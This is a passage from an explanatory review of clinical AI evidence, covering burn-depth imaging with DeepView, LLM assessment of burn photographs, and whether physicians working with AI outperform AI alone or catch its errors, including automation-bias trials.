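| Total | 220 | 9,780 | 10,000 |

The AI was correct on 95.7% of points. A program that called every point "healing" would be correct on about 97.8%, but it would miss every deep burn. The AI's map is still informative, because a point it marked as non-healing was about 14 times as likely to be non-healing as an average point, and only about 0.5% of unmarked points failed to heal.

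Non-healing skin was rare because Tan and colleagues included only patients who did not need surgery or had declined it. Their 95% confidence interval for sensitivity, 79.2% to 79.5%, is too narrow. It would be plausible only if each of 24 million pixels were independent evidence, but neighbouring pixels in a wound tend to heal or fail to heal together, and all the non-healing skin could have come from a handful of patients.

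Specificity was 96.1% in Britain and 61.2% in America, but the British figure counts pixels and the American one counts images, so the gap also doesn't show that the technology raised fewer false alarms in Britain. If a program wrongly coloured a tenth of the area as non-healing in 39 of 100 equal-sized burns that all healed, the same maps would give a specificity of 61% per image, because 39 images contain a false alarm, and 96.1% per pixel, because the coloured patches make up only 3.9% of the total area. The patients differed as well, since the American study did not exclude people who needed surgery.

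British researchers who counted whole wounds got a specificity close to the American one. The abstracts of the *21st Congress of the European Burns Association (EBA)* include their report on 30 wounds at a regional burns centre. DeepView marked nothing on 13 of them, and all 13 healed without surgery. It flagged the other 17, but 6 of those healed within 21 days, so its specificity was 68%.

The most direct British comparison with specialists is less encouraging for DeepView. *Multispectral Imaging and Assessment of Burns Healing Potential* (Snelling, Abouhadid and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepView with specialist clinicians on 98 burn areas in 55 adults at a burns service in Bristol. Both had a sensitivity of 58%. DeepView's specificity was 86% and the clinicians' was 79%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The reported rates imply that only about 26 areas failed to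 heal and that DeepView and the clinicians each identified about 15 of them, so the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either.

Snelling and colleagues also left out patients who had grafts, which excluded many of the deep burns that surgeons recognise most easily. But they accepted patients up to seven days after injury, when clinicians judge better than on the first day. The studies suggest that DeepView helps most in the first two or three days, before a burn's depth becomes easier to see. To confirm this, researchers would have to compare DeepView and specialists on the same wounds day by day.

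### LLMs looking at burn photographs

Emergency physicians can already use a phone to show a burn to a general-purpose LLM, although these models weren't designed to assess burns. Aykut and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on photographs of 64 burn areas from 52 patients at a Turkish emergency department. Eighteen emergency physicians judged the same photographs, and a panel of one burn surgeon and two emergency physicians supplied the reference answers.

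GPT-5's estimates of burn size were off by an average of 1.4 percentage points of total body surface area, compared with 0.9 for the physicians' median estimate. The difference was within the 3-point margin the researchers had set in advance. Under the Parkland formula, an error of 1.4 points would change the amount of fluid calculated for the scalded woman by about 400 millilitres over 24 hours.

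GPT-5 did much worse at judging depth. It agreed with the panel on 48 of the 64 areas, or 75%, but a program that answered "superficial" every time would have agreed on 47. The panel judged 17 areas to be deep, and GPT-5 called 14 of those superficial, including the only full-thickness burn. The physicians' most common answer matched the panel on 54 areas. The panel worked from the same photographs, so these figures measure agreement with experts and not whether the burns healed.

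LLMs did better in smaller tests. In *Management of Burns* (Marcaccini, Seth and colleagues, 2025), specialists rated ChatGPT-4o's descriptions of ten burn images at 4.8 out of 5 on average. The images were sharp and came from public databases, so they may have been in the model's training data. In *Evaluating ChatGPT’s Potential as a Burn Evaluation Tool in Acute Care Settings* (Egro, Henderson and Liu, 2026), which used 20 images, ChatGPT agreed with burn surgeons' consensus on depth 80% of the time, but on none of the superficial burns. GPT-5 had called almost everything superficial in another test. A hospital could not correct for an error whose direction changes between tests.

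Newer models still make sizeable errors even in estimating burn size. *Burn Extent and Fitzpatrick Skin Tone Assessment from Clinical Photographs* (Güler, Kraus and colleagues, July 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 on 153 photographs, five times each. Between 70% and 78% of the models' TBSA estimates were within 2 percentage points of the figure two physicians had agreed on. None of the burns covered more than 19% of the body, so the results may not apply to the scalded woman's 22.5% burn.

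The models also estimated how much of each photograph the burn filled, which the researchers could check by counting pixels. All three overestimated small burns and underestimated large ones. Their answers also varied when the researchers repeated a question. For a typical photograph, Gemini's highest and lowest answers were 25 percentage points apart, and Fable 5's were 5 points apart.

Averaging the five answers barely helped, because most of the error was systematic. Multiplying Gemini's average answers by a fixed correction factor cut its average error from about 18 points to 8. Güler and colleagues did not test burn depth, so it is unknown whether newer models also tend to call deep burns superficial, as GPT-5 did.

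### Darker skin, hands and faces

In published averages, AI is more accurate than clinicians. *Performance and Bias of AI-Assisted Burn Depth Assessment Compared with Clinician Accuracy* (Usman, Andreadis and Crombie, 2026) pooled seven studies with 3,050 images and found that AI was right 85% of the time. Its average for clinicians judging partial-thickness burns was 67%. The two averages may cover different mixes of easy and difficult wounds, so the 18-point gap is only a rough guide. *Artificial Intelligence in Burn Assessment* (Carter, Fedor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies and also found high accuracy, but concluded that the studies' methods and measures varied too much for good comparisons.

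An average of 85% can also hide worse results for some patients. In the review by Usman and colleagues, AI made 22% more errors on darker skin. If that is a relative increase, 15 errors per 100 images would become about 18. Fewer than 10% of the images showed skin types V or VI, the two darkest on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale. Skin pigment changes how redness and pallor look, so a program trained mainly on pale skin may misread a burn on dark skin.

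The disparity varies with the program and the task. *Development and evaluation of deep learning algorithms for assessment of acute burns* describes two programs that work from ordinary photographs. The program that classified burns by whether they needed surgery was more accurate on lighter skin, while the program that located burns was more accurate on darker skin. For DeepView, Carter, Shupp and colleagues found no significant link between sensitivity and either race or skin tone. This is somewhat reassuring, but they used a strict significance threshold of 0.01, which makes real differences easier to miss. They also did not analyse specificity, so DeepView could still raise more false alarms on dark skin.

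Burn size can also make a disparity look larger than it is. All three LLMs in the study by Güler and colleagues made larger TBSA errors on dark skin, but the patients with dark skin also had larger burns (a median of 6% of the body, compared with 2%). After adjusting for burn size, the researchers no longer detected a difference, though 29 images of dark skin were too few to rule one out.

There is also little evidence for some parts of the body where a deep burn can do the most harm. A tight scar can stop a hand from opening or an eyelid from closing. But the American DeepView study excluded patients whose burns affected only the head, face, neck, hands, feet, genitals or joints, and Tan and colleagues excluded burns of the face, neck, hands and feet.

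A British pilot has started to fill this gap. Supparamaniam, Tan and Lewis (2026) imaged burns of the hands, feet, face and joints in 33 patients and found a sensitivity of 79.0%, almost the same as elsewhere on the body. Specificity was lower, at 91.4%. The positive predictive value was still 31.4% despite the lower specificity, but only because non-healing skin was about twice as common, at roughly 4.7% of the area by the same calculation as before. Spectral AI (2026) reports that it is running a larger British study of the head, hands and feet, which had enrolled ten patients by November 2026.

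### A burn unit and a hospital without one

A burn surgeon can also judge depth by touch, order a laser Doppler scan and look again in two days. In a burn unit, DeepView would mainly help surgeons decide earlier about intermediate burns, which could spare some patients who need a graft days of waiting. The main danger is that a false positive will lead a surgeon to operate too soon.

In an emergency department without a burn specialist, staff mostly have to decide whether to send the patient home or to a burn centre. A false alarm might lead to an unnecessary journey or video call, which is much less serious than needless surgery. A missed deep burn could delay treatment by a week or more if nobody arranged a follow-up visit.

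Suppose 1,000 people arrive at a hospital with burns and 100 of them have deep burns, a share chosen only for illustration. If the rates reported in the American study held, DeepView would flag 436 people, 87 of them correctly, and 13 of the 564 people it cleared (about 2%) would have a deep burn. Burn physicians with the accuracy reported in the same study would flag 229 people, 41 of them correctly, and about 8% of the people they cleared would have a deep burn. DeepView would be only slightly more reliable than the physicians when it flagged a burn, at about 20% correct compared with 18%, but much safer when it cleared one. A small hospital could use it to decide who can go home with a dressing appointment, but would overwhelm its burn centre if it transferred everyone DeepView flagged.

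Emergency physicians may gain more from such a tool than burn surgeons, although the one study that compared them did not find this. In *The First Reader Study of Burn Wounds with Predictive Artificial Intelligence Analysis* (Savetamal, Carter and colleagues, 2026), 54 emergency physicians and 46 burn surgeons chose between surgery and conservative treatment for ten wounds. The probability of a correct choice rose from 61% to 89% after they saw the AI's map, with no significant difference between the two professions before or after. But everyone worked from digital images, so the surgeons could not touch the wounds. At the bedside, surgeons would probably be more accurate before seeing the map and so have less room to improve.

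Spectral AI is building its first 30 American devices for burn centres, which already have specialists. Emergency departments elsewhere are more likely to have access to a general-purpose LLM, the kind of software that misclassified 14 of 17 deep burns as superficial. An accurate depth map would not change the first decision for the scalded woman, because her age, the size of her burn and her breathing already justify sending her to a burn centre. It would be more useful for someone with a palm-sized forearm scald, whom a busy department might otherwise send home without a follow-up appointment.

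## Does a physician with AI do better than AI alone?

Most hospitals that buy diagnostic software will have clinicians use it, so how well clinicians diagnose with the software matters more to them than whether it outperforms clinicians. Physicians with AI usually diagnose at least as well as physicians without it. But in experiments that also test the AI alone, people working with AI do worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

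### When overruling the machine pays

Emanuel's arithmetic about human reviewers also gives the main condition for complementarity. If a machine is right with probability *a*, and a clinician corrects a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overrides a share *w* of its right answers, the pair's accuracy is *a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *aw*. The pair therefore beats the machine only if

(1 − *a*)*c* > *aw*

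Complementarity also requires the pair to beat the clinician, but that follows automatically if the machine is the better of the two.

If a machine is right 80% of the time and a clinician corrects half its errors, then among 1,000 patients the machine makes 200 errors and the clinician fixes 100. Wrongly overriding 100 of the machine's 800 right answers, or one in eight, would cancel that gain. If the machine is right 95% of the time, it makes 50 errors and the clinician fixes 25, so wrongly overriding 25 of the 950 right answers, or one in 38, would cancel the gain.

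The clinician may also correct a smaller share of a machine's errors as machines improve, because the mistakes any physician would notice are likely to disappear first. The table shows how many of the machine's correct answers a clinician can override before the two together do worse than the machine alone.

| Machine's accuracy | Clinician corrects half its errors | Clinician corrects a fifth |
|---|---|---|
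| 67% | 1 in 4 | 1 in 10 |
| 80% | 1 in 8 | 1 in 20 |
| 95% | 1 in 38 | 1 in 95 |
| 99% | 1 in 198 | 1 in 495 |

The first row roughly matches o1's result at triage in Boston, where its lists missed the diagnosis in 25 of 76 patients. A physician who corrected half of those lists could have spoiled 12 of the 51 good ones and still done slightly better than o1 alone. A physician therefore has more room to improve on the AI when the record is nearly empty than when the case is neatly written up, though newer models probably leave less room in both situations.

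A physician improves on a program's accuracy only by correcting more of its answers than they spoil. In the earlier invented example, the physician was right in 12 of the 20 cases the program got wrong. If the physician had always overruled the program when they disagreed, they would have corrected those 12 errors but spoiled 22 right answers, and the pair would have scored 70%, compared with 80% for the program alone. The more accurate the program, the stronger the reason for overruling it has to be, as human-engine chess teams found when engines improved.

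The condition leaves out an important contribution, the information a clinician gathers. A clinician who discovers that the scalded woman's ankles have been swelling, and records it, raises *a* without overruling the AI. When an experiment gives the AI a finished case, the AI's score includes the benefit of that work.

### Six written cases

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) reports the best-known test of a physician-AI pair, a randomised trial. Fifty American physicians, five of them in emergency medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual sources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4.

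Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The true difference could plausibly be anything from a 4-point loss to an 8-point gain. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the cases directly, it scored 92%, 16 points higher than the physicians who used it.

Nobody knows why. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, lists proposed explanations, including poor prompts, attachment to a first impression and dismissal of correct suggestions, but notes that the trial tested none of them. Inexperience probably contributed, since 14 of the 50 physicians had used this kind of chatbot at most once and the researchers provided no training.

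The 92% is GPT-4's score on a grading rubric, not the share of cases it diagnosed correctly. Graders could award 19 points per case, including only 2 for the final diagnosis and 12 for findings that supported or opposed three candidate diagnoses. A blank earned nothing, so an LLM that wrote out every finding could outscore a hurried physician who had the right disease in mind but left findings out. These scores can't be used in the complementarity condition because it requires a count of right and wrong answers.

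Even without a physician, GPT-4 relied on human work. The researchers had refined its prompt over several attempts, and clinicians had already questioned and examined the patients and summarised the results. Goh and colleagues warn against reading the trial as support for diagnosis without a physician. Its cases contained the kind of information available at a first evaluation, so the reasoning resembles emergency work, but much of that work was done before the task began.

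Brodeur and colleagues later gave the early version of o1 the same six cases, along with five about management, meaning what to do next for a patient. The physicians' scores come from the earlier trials.

| Median score | Diagnostic cases | Management cases |
|---|---|---|
| Early o1 alone | 97% | 89% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 42% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 76% | 41% |
| Physicians with usual sources | 74% | 34% |

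On the diagnostic cases, o1's lead over unaided physicians narrowly missed statistical significance because the model answered each of the six cases only once. For management decisions, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested a larger group of 92 physicians, including 18 in emergency medicine. GPT-4 did help here, but the physicians who used it only matched the performance of GPT-4 alone.

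No physician in these trials had o1, so the gap between 89% and 41% does not show that physicians using it would score lower than o1 alone. The scoring also favoured long answers. As allenlimd notes, one question about unexplained weight loss had 19 points spread over 22 items, with no deduction for needless tests. An abdominal CT scan earned one point, the same as asking whether the patient could afford food.

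### Better than the human, or better than both

Six cases can't settle a general question, but a review of 106 experiments points the same way. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If scores on a test typically spread by 15 points, a *g* of 0.64 is a difference of about 10 points.

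People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.64, which is augmentation. But they fell short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23, which is the opposite of complementarity. A vendor could truthfully advertise the first result without mentioning the second.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments shows the pattern clearly, because the AI was right 73% of the time on both of these tasks:

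| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

On the bird pictures, people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors the AI made. On the hotel reviews, they introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. If so, a burn surgeon could gain a lot from a mediocre depth classifier, while a tired generalist with a strong LLM would do better than they would alone but worse than the LLM alone.

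Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents repeat the analysis for generative AI, which includes LLMs, using results the agents extracted from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. That shortfall looks bigger than the one found in 2024, but the margins of error overlap. The new estimate also uses only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most researchers never tested the AI alone.

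These averages mix doctors with students and paid online volunteers, and diagnosis with many other tasks, so they are only a starting expectation for an emergency department. Comparing a physician and AI working together with "the better of the two" also sets a higher standard than a hospital's choice requires, because researchers can see afterwards which one did better. A hospital that doesn't yet know how accurate the software is on its own patients might sensibly prefer the pair, even if it is never the best option, because it is unlikely to be the worst.

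### Who answers first

The disappointing result in the trial by Goh and colleagues led Everett, Bunning and colleagues, a group that included several of the same researchers, to try a different arrangement. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* reused the six cases and the scoring with a customised GPT-4. The model set its own analysis beside the physician's, marked where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticised both. Seventy physicians took part, nearly all in internal medicine.

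Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first and then consulted the AI improved from 75% to 82%. The AI alone averaged 87%. (The abstract gives 90%, apparently the rounded median.) Neither group differed significantly from the AI, so the physicians roughly matched it instead of trailing it by 16 points, but they did not beat it.

Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement to the design because GPT-4's own score hardly changed between the two trials. But about 39% of the physicians in the later trial used generative AI every week, compared with 16% in the earlier one, and a member of the research team showed the physicians how to paste in the whole case. Some of the improvement could come from practice and this short lesson.

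Separating those causes would take a trial that randomly assigned physicians to receive the training or not. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial with 60 physicians in Pakistan, but all of them had received the training before the researchers randomly assigned half to use an LLM. The trial can therefore show how much an LLM helps trained physicians, but not how much the training helps.

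Whether physicians answered before or after seeing the AI's analysis mattered most for the decisions that affect a patient, the final diagnosis and the next steps. Physicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on these decisions than those who answered before seeing it. In the group that answered first, the AI's opinion improved the decisions in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

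When the physician answered first, those answers also apparently influenced the AI's, even though the researchers had instructed it to analyse each case before considering them. This is a drawback because an AI that repeats the physician's diagnoses can't catch mistakes in them. In a sample of 29 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in matching cases where the AI had not seen a physician's answers.

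Emergency departments would find this hard to avoid, because the note that the software reads often already contains the physician's suspicion. The software could instead write its list from the triage note and the first results, and save it before the physician's assessment enters the record. The physician would then have to decide whether to look at the list before or after seeing the patient. None of the trials here tested which is better, because their participants did not see patients.

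### Students who beat the software, and physicians who didn't

A person working with AI can do better than either alone. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026), German medical students were given three written cases of joint and immune disease. Students with GPT-4o ranked the right diagnosis first in 77.5% of their answers, compared with 71.6% for GPT-4o alone and 32.4% for students without it.

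We can test this condition on real people with the published figures. The 34 students with GPT-4o gave 102 answers. The software was right in 73 and wrong in 29. By calculation, the students corrected 14 of the 29 errors (48%) and wrongly overrode 8 of the 73 right answers (11%). Wrongly overriding 14 right answers (19%) would have erased their advantage. If they had corrected and overridden at the same rates with software that was right 90% of the time, they would have been right only about 85% of the time.

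One case accounted for 28 of GPT-4o's 29 errors. A 20-year-old woman had rheumatoid arthritis, but GPT-4o usually suggested juvenile arthritis, which by definition starts before the age of 16. Of the 34 students, 25 had the right diagnosis before they consulted GPT-4o and only 18 had it afterwards. Two students asked GPT-4o about the age limit and kept their correct diagnosis. In the other two cases, GPT-4o was right 67 times out of 68, and the students who used it were right 61 times.

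The students beat GPT-4o overall, although they did worse than it on two cases and worse on the third than they had unaided. Their advantage came from already knowing about the one disease it kept getting wrong. Giving that case to the students and the other two to the software would have worked better still, but only if someone had known in advance which case GPT-4o would get wrong.

Some of the same researchers then ran a similar trial, ALLIANCE, with 82 physicians at seven institutions in Germany and Norway. The trial tested Prof. Valmed, an LLM that European regulators have cleared for medical use. The three cases were much harder, and only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), physicians with the software put the right diagnosis first in 33.3% of cases, compared with 35.0% for physicians with their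 usual sources and 33.3% for the software alone.

The software was wrong two times in three, so it should have been easy to improve on. Physicians using it were only as accurate as the software alone, which suggests that most of them either accepted its answer or had no better one. MedPage Today reports that the researchers found signs of heavy over-reliance on the software and little under-reliance. The physicians' average confidence after using it was 57%, well above their 33% accuracy.

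ALLIANCE also shows why a trial needs a control group. Physicians' accuracy rose from 22% before they used the software to 33% afterwards, but colleagues using ordinary sources reached 35%. The software's advantage was speed, with physicians taking 94 seconds per case instead of 206.

Saving almost two minutes on each difficult diagnosis would be valuable to a physician looking after a dozen emergency patients, if accuracy held up. But rare rheumatic diseases are an unusual test. An emergency physician knows heart attacks and lung clots far better than most of these participants knew familial Mediterranean fever, an inherited inflammatory disease, so would have a better chance of spotting the software's mistakes.

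### Sound advice that clinicians did not follow

All of these trials used written cases, but the Kenyan trial that Ranji cites against Emanuel tested an LLM with real patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues built GPT-4o into the electronic records of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see most patients there, worked with or without the LLM. It read their notes during the visit and offered advice without being asked.

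Among about 9,300 patients, treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of those whose officer had the LLM and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the LLM, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The estimates range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Officers with the LLM wrote better notes, and reviewers were more likely to find their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate.

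A panel of experts also reviewed 1,000 of the LLM's most serious warnings and judged 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573, and not at all in 232.

The officers ignored 232 warnings. Even if those included all 42 bad warnings and all 40 neutral ones, at least 150 were sound. By the panel's standard, an officer who obeyed every warning would have done better. But the panel saw only the records, while the officers saw the patients and may have known, for example, that a family could not pay for a test. Ignoring sound advice also rarely did visible harm, since about 98% of patients recovered without treatment failure either way.

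Agweyu and colleagues did not test the LLM alone, so their trial can't show whether the officers improved on it. Its results also transfer poorly to emergency departments, because the researchers left out anyone who needed immediate stabilisation, only 1.5% of the patients were over 55, and most had an infection or a fever. With so few failures, even a useful tool had little to prevent. A trial in an emergency department would have more serious outcomes to measure, so it would need fewer patients to detect the same proportional benefit. The tendency of busy clinicians to disregard good warnings probably does carry over, since a physician on a crowded night shift has at least as many reasons to do so.

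### Letting AI decide who looks

In most of these arrangements, the person and the AI answer the same question, and the person then chooses between the answers. They could instead do different parts of the task. Only 3 of the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024 assigned separate parts in advance, and their average gain over the better of the person or AI alone was too uncertain to support a conclusion. In their 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work, but they call this finding exploratory because those experiments may also differ from the rest in other ways.

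The best medical example is a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues published its full results in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software scored each scan for risk. One radiologist read most scans, and two read those with the highest scores. The radiologists could also see what the software had marked.

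Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and did not cause more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common, though the difference was not statistically significant. In interim results, the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower.

This is stronger evidence than any of the written cases, because the trial was large and followed real women long enough to find the cancers that screening had missed. But no group had its scans read by software alone, so the trial shows that radiologists did better with AI than without it, but not whether they did better than AI alone. The Dutch strategy described earlier, in which software made the final decision on scans it classified with high confidence, comes closer to testing that.

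An emergency department could use software in the same way, to choose which patients a senior physician should see for a second time. Every patient would still see a clinician, and the software could only add attention. But emergency records are less uniform than mammograms, and one may omit the symptom that should have raised the score. Burn assessment is a closer match to mammography. A hospital without a burn unit could photograph every burn, have software score the photographs and send the worrying ones to a burn surgeon the same day.

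### What the condition implies for burns

A surgeon could still add a lot to AI's assessment of burn depth. Based on the American study, if half of 200 patients had deep burns, DeepView would judge 148 patients correctly and 52 incorrectly. A surgeon who corrected half of those errors could wrongly override about one in six correct judgments before the pair did worse than DeepView alone. The surgeon might well correct a large share of the errors, because surgeons can also examine the wound by touch.

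Nobody has measured whether a physician with AI does better than AI alone. The American study compared DeepView with physicians who did not use its maps. The reader study by Savetamal and colleagues compared clinicians with themselves, before and after they saw the AI's map, so it showed only how the map augmented their judgment. A proper test would measure the accuracy of surgeons at the bedside with the map, surgeons at the bedside without it, and the map alone, all on the same wounds.

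Such a test should also weigh the errors by the harm they do, because the condition gives every error equal weight. If changing a right answer to a wrong one does *k* times as much harm as leaving an error uncorrected, the pair does less harm than the AI alone only if (1 − *a*)*c* > *kaw*. Suppose a surgeon reviews only the 126 burns that DeepView flags in the same 200 patients, rightly clears 20 of the 39 false alarms and wrongly clears 11 of the 87 deep burns. The pair makes nine fewer errors than DeepView, but it misses 24 deep burns instead of 13. The surgeon's review is an improvement only if missing a deep burn does less than about twice as much harm as a false alarm.

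That is more likely in a burn unit, where the surgeon will see the wound again, than in an emergency department that sends the patient home. A surgeon who makes the same decisions with the same software in both places could improve care in the burn unit and worsen it in the emergency department.

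## Can clinicians catch the machine's mistakes?

Clinicians catch some of a machine's mistakes, but not reliably. In one experiment, even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong answer on more than half of the scans where the AI's advice was wrong. In another, explaining the AI's advice did little to protect clinicians from its mistakes. Wrong advice also still misled physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Urging clinicians to be more suspicious would not solve the problem, because they also reject a good deal of correct advice.

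### What a clinician needs in order to catch an error

Human oversight works only if the clinician notices that something may be wrong, has independent grounds for doubting the machine, has time to check, and is free to overrule it. A crowded emergency department makes all of this harder.

Suppose an LLM lists heart failure first for the scalded woman and leaves out a burned airway. The list reads as fluently as a correct one, and nothing on the screen marks the omission. *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* reports interviews with 22 professionals, 17 of whom worried about confidently stated errors like this. A consultant surgeon said that a junior doctor's mistakes usually show, for example in "the uncertainty in their voice". The software gives no such signs to a busy physician who relies on them to decide what to check.

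A physician who has heard the woman's hoarse voice has independent grounds for doubting the list, but one who has read only the same notes as the software may well miss what it missed. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) argue that a second reader reduces errors only if the two fail on different cases. They cite a 1980s experiment in which 27 separately written versions of a program failed together far more often than expected by chance, and they note that clinicians and LLMs can both fail on difficult cases. But they also cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases, in which a physician's errors overlapped less with an LLM's than two LLMs' errors did with each other. A physician may therefore be a better check on an LLM than another LLM.

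To catch a program's mistakes, physicians also have to be good at the task themselves. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians working without AI chose the best treatment in 47.1% of 225 decisions about complicated sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Physicians who err that often have weak grounds for overruling a program when they notice that they disagree with it.

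Checking takes time. A physician who spent five minutes checking the diagnosis of each of twelve patients would need an hour, and new test results might change several diagnoses in that time. Clinicians who are allowed to overrule the software can also find it hard to do so in practice. If a junior doctor has to justify every disagreement with the software to a senior colleague, but never has to justify agreeing, it is easier to agree. A physician who suspects a clot also needs a way to move the patient up if the software has put them at the back of the queue for a scan.

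### Biased advice about breathless patients

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested clinicians' oversight of AI in cases of acute respiratory failure, a problem that emergency physicians see constantly. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read case descriptions with chest X-rays and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the illness.

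The clinicians judged two patients without AI. For six others, they saw predictions from an AI model, a standard one for three patients and a deliberately biased one for the other three. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap explanation, which coloured the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

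| AI predictions | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

With heatmaps, clinicians regained about two of the eleven points they had lost to the biased models, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith report that some heatmaps plainly highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of patients over 80. To benefit, a clinician had to work out what the coloured patch over the bones meant and then decide that it made the prediction unreliable. A heatmap also shows only where a model found its evidence, so if a model mistook the fluid of heart failure for pneumonia, the colour would be over the lungs, where a clinician would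 expect it.

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result from 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

Without heatmaps, the biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy about four times as much as the standard model raised it. If both effects held in a hospital, clinicians would be less accurate overall with a model than without one once more than about one prediction in five was biased. Few hospitals would keep a model that was biased so often, but a model that is accurate on average can still be biased against one group. Jenna Wiens, a senior researcher on the study, gives the example of a model trained on records in which doctors had underdiagnosed heart failure in women. Its average accuracy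 might look fine while its predictions misled clinicians about women.

### How much experience helps

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), measured it in 27 radiologists, who rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. The researchers supplied suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

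| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The supposed AI was right on 28 of the 40 scans, or 70%. Accuracy calculated from the table was about 62% for the inexperienced radiologists and about 71% for the very experienced ones. Only the very experienced group, which had just five members, did as well as the system it was supposed to be checking.

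*Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying these figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated. A hospital would also be unlikely to buy a system that was wrong on 12 of 40 scans. But clinicians might watch a more accurate system less closely, so they would not necessarily be better at catching its remaining errors.

Experience gave more protection from the AI's mistakes in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers looked for bulging arteries on brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers judged the scan normal in 19 of 30 readings when working alone, but in only 7 of 30 with the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

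Both experiments suggest that the clinicians who most need help from software are the least able to spot its mistakes. In a hospital without a burn unit, they include emergency physicians, even senior ones, who see a deep burn only a few times a year.

### Physicians trained to doubt AI

Clinicians may find an LLM's advice harder to resist than a numerical score because it comes with reasons. In a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases and the option of reading ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

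Physicians who received the error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received the flawed advice scored 73.3%. Their first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14 percentage points for reasoning and 18 for first choice. The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so the difference on those cases was probably about twice as large. Using the advice was optional, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants consulted it.

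The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it does not show how either group would have done without an LLM. It also does not show that the course was useless, because there was no untrained group. The physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and no other patients to look after. The trial's registry entry on MedPath lists time pressure, fatigue and high patient volume as likely to make automation bias worse. The trial did not test that prediction, but if it is right, physicians on a night shift would catch fewer errors than these did.

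### Rejecting good advice

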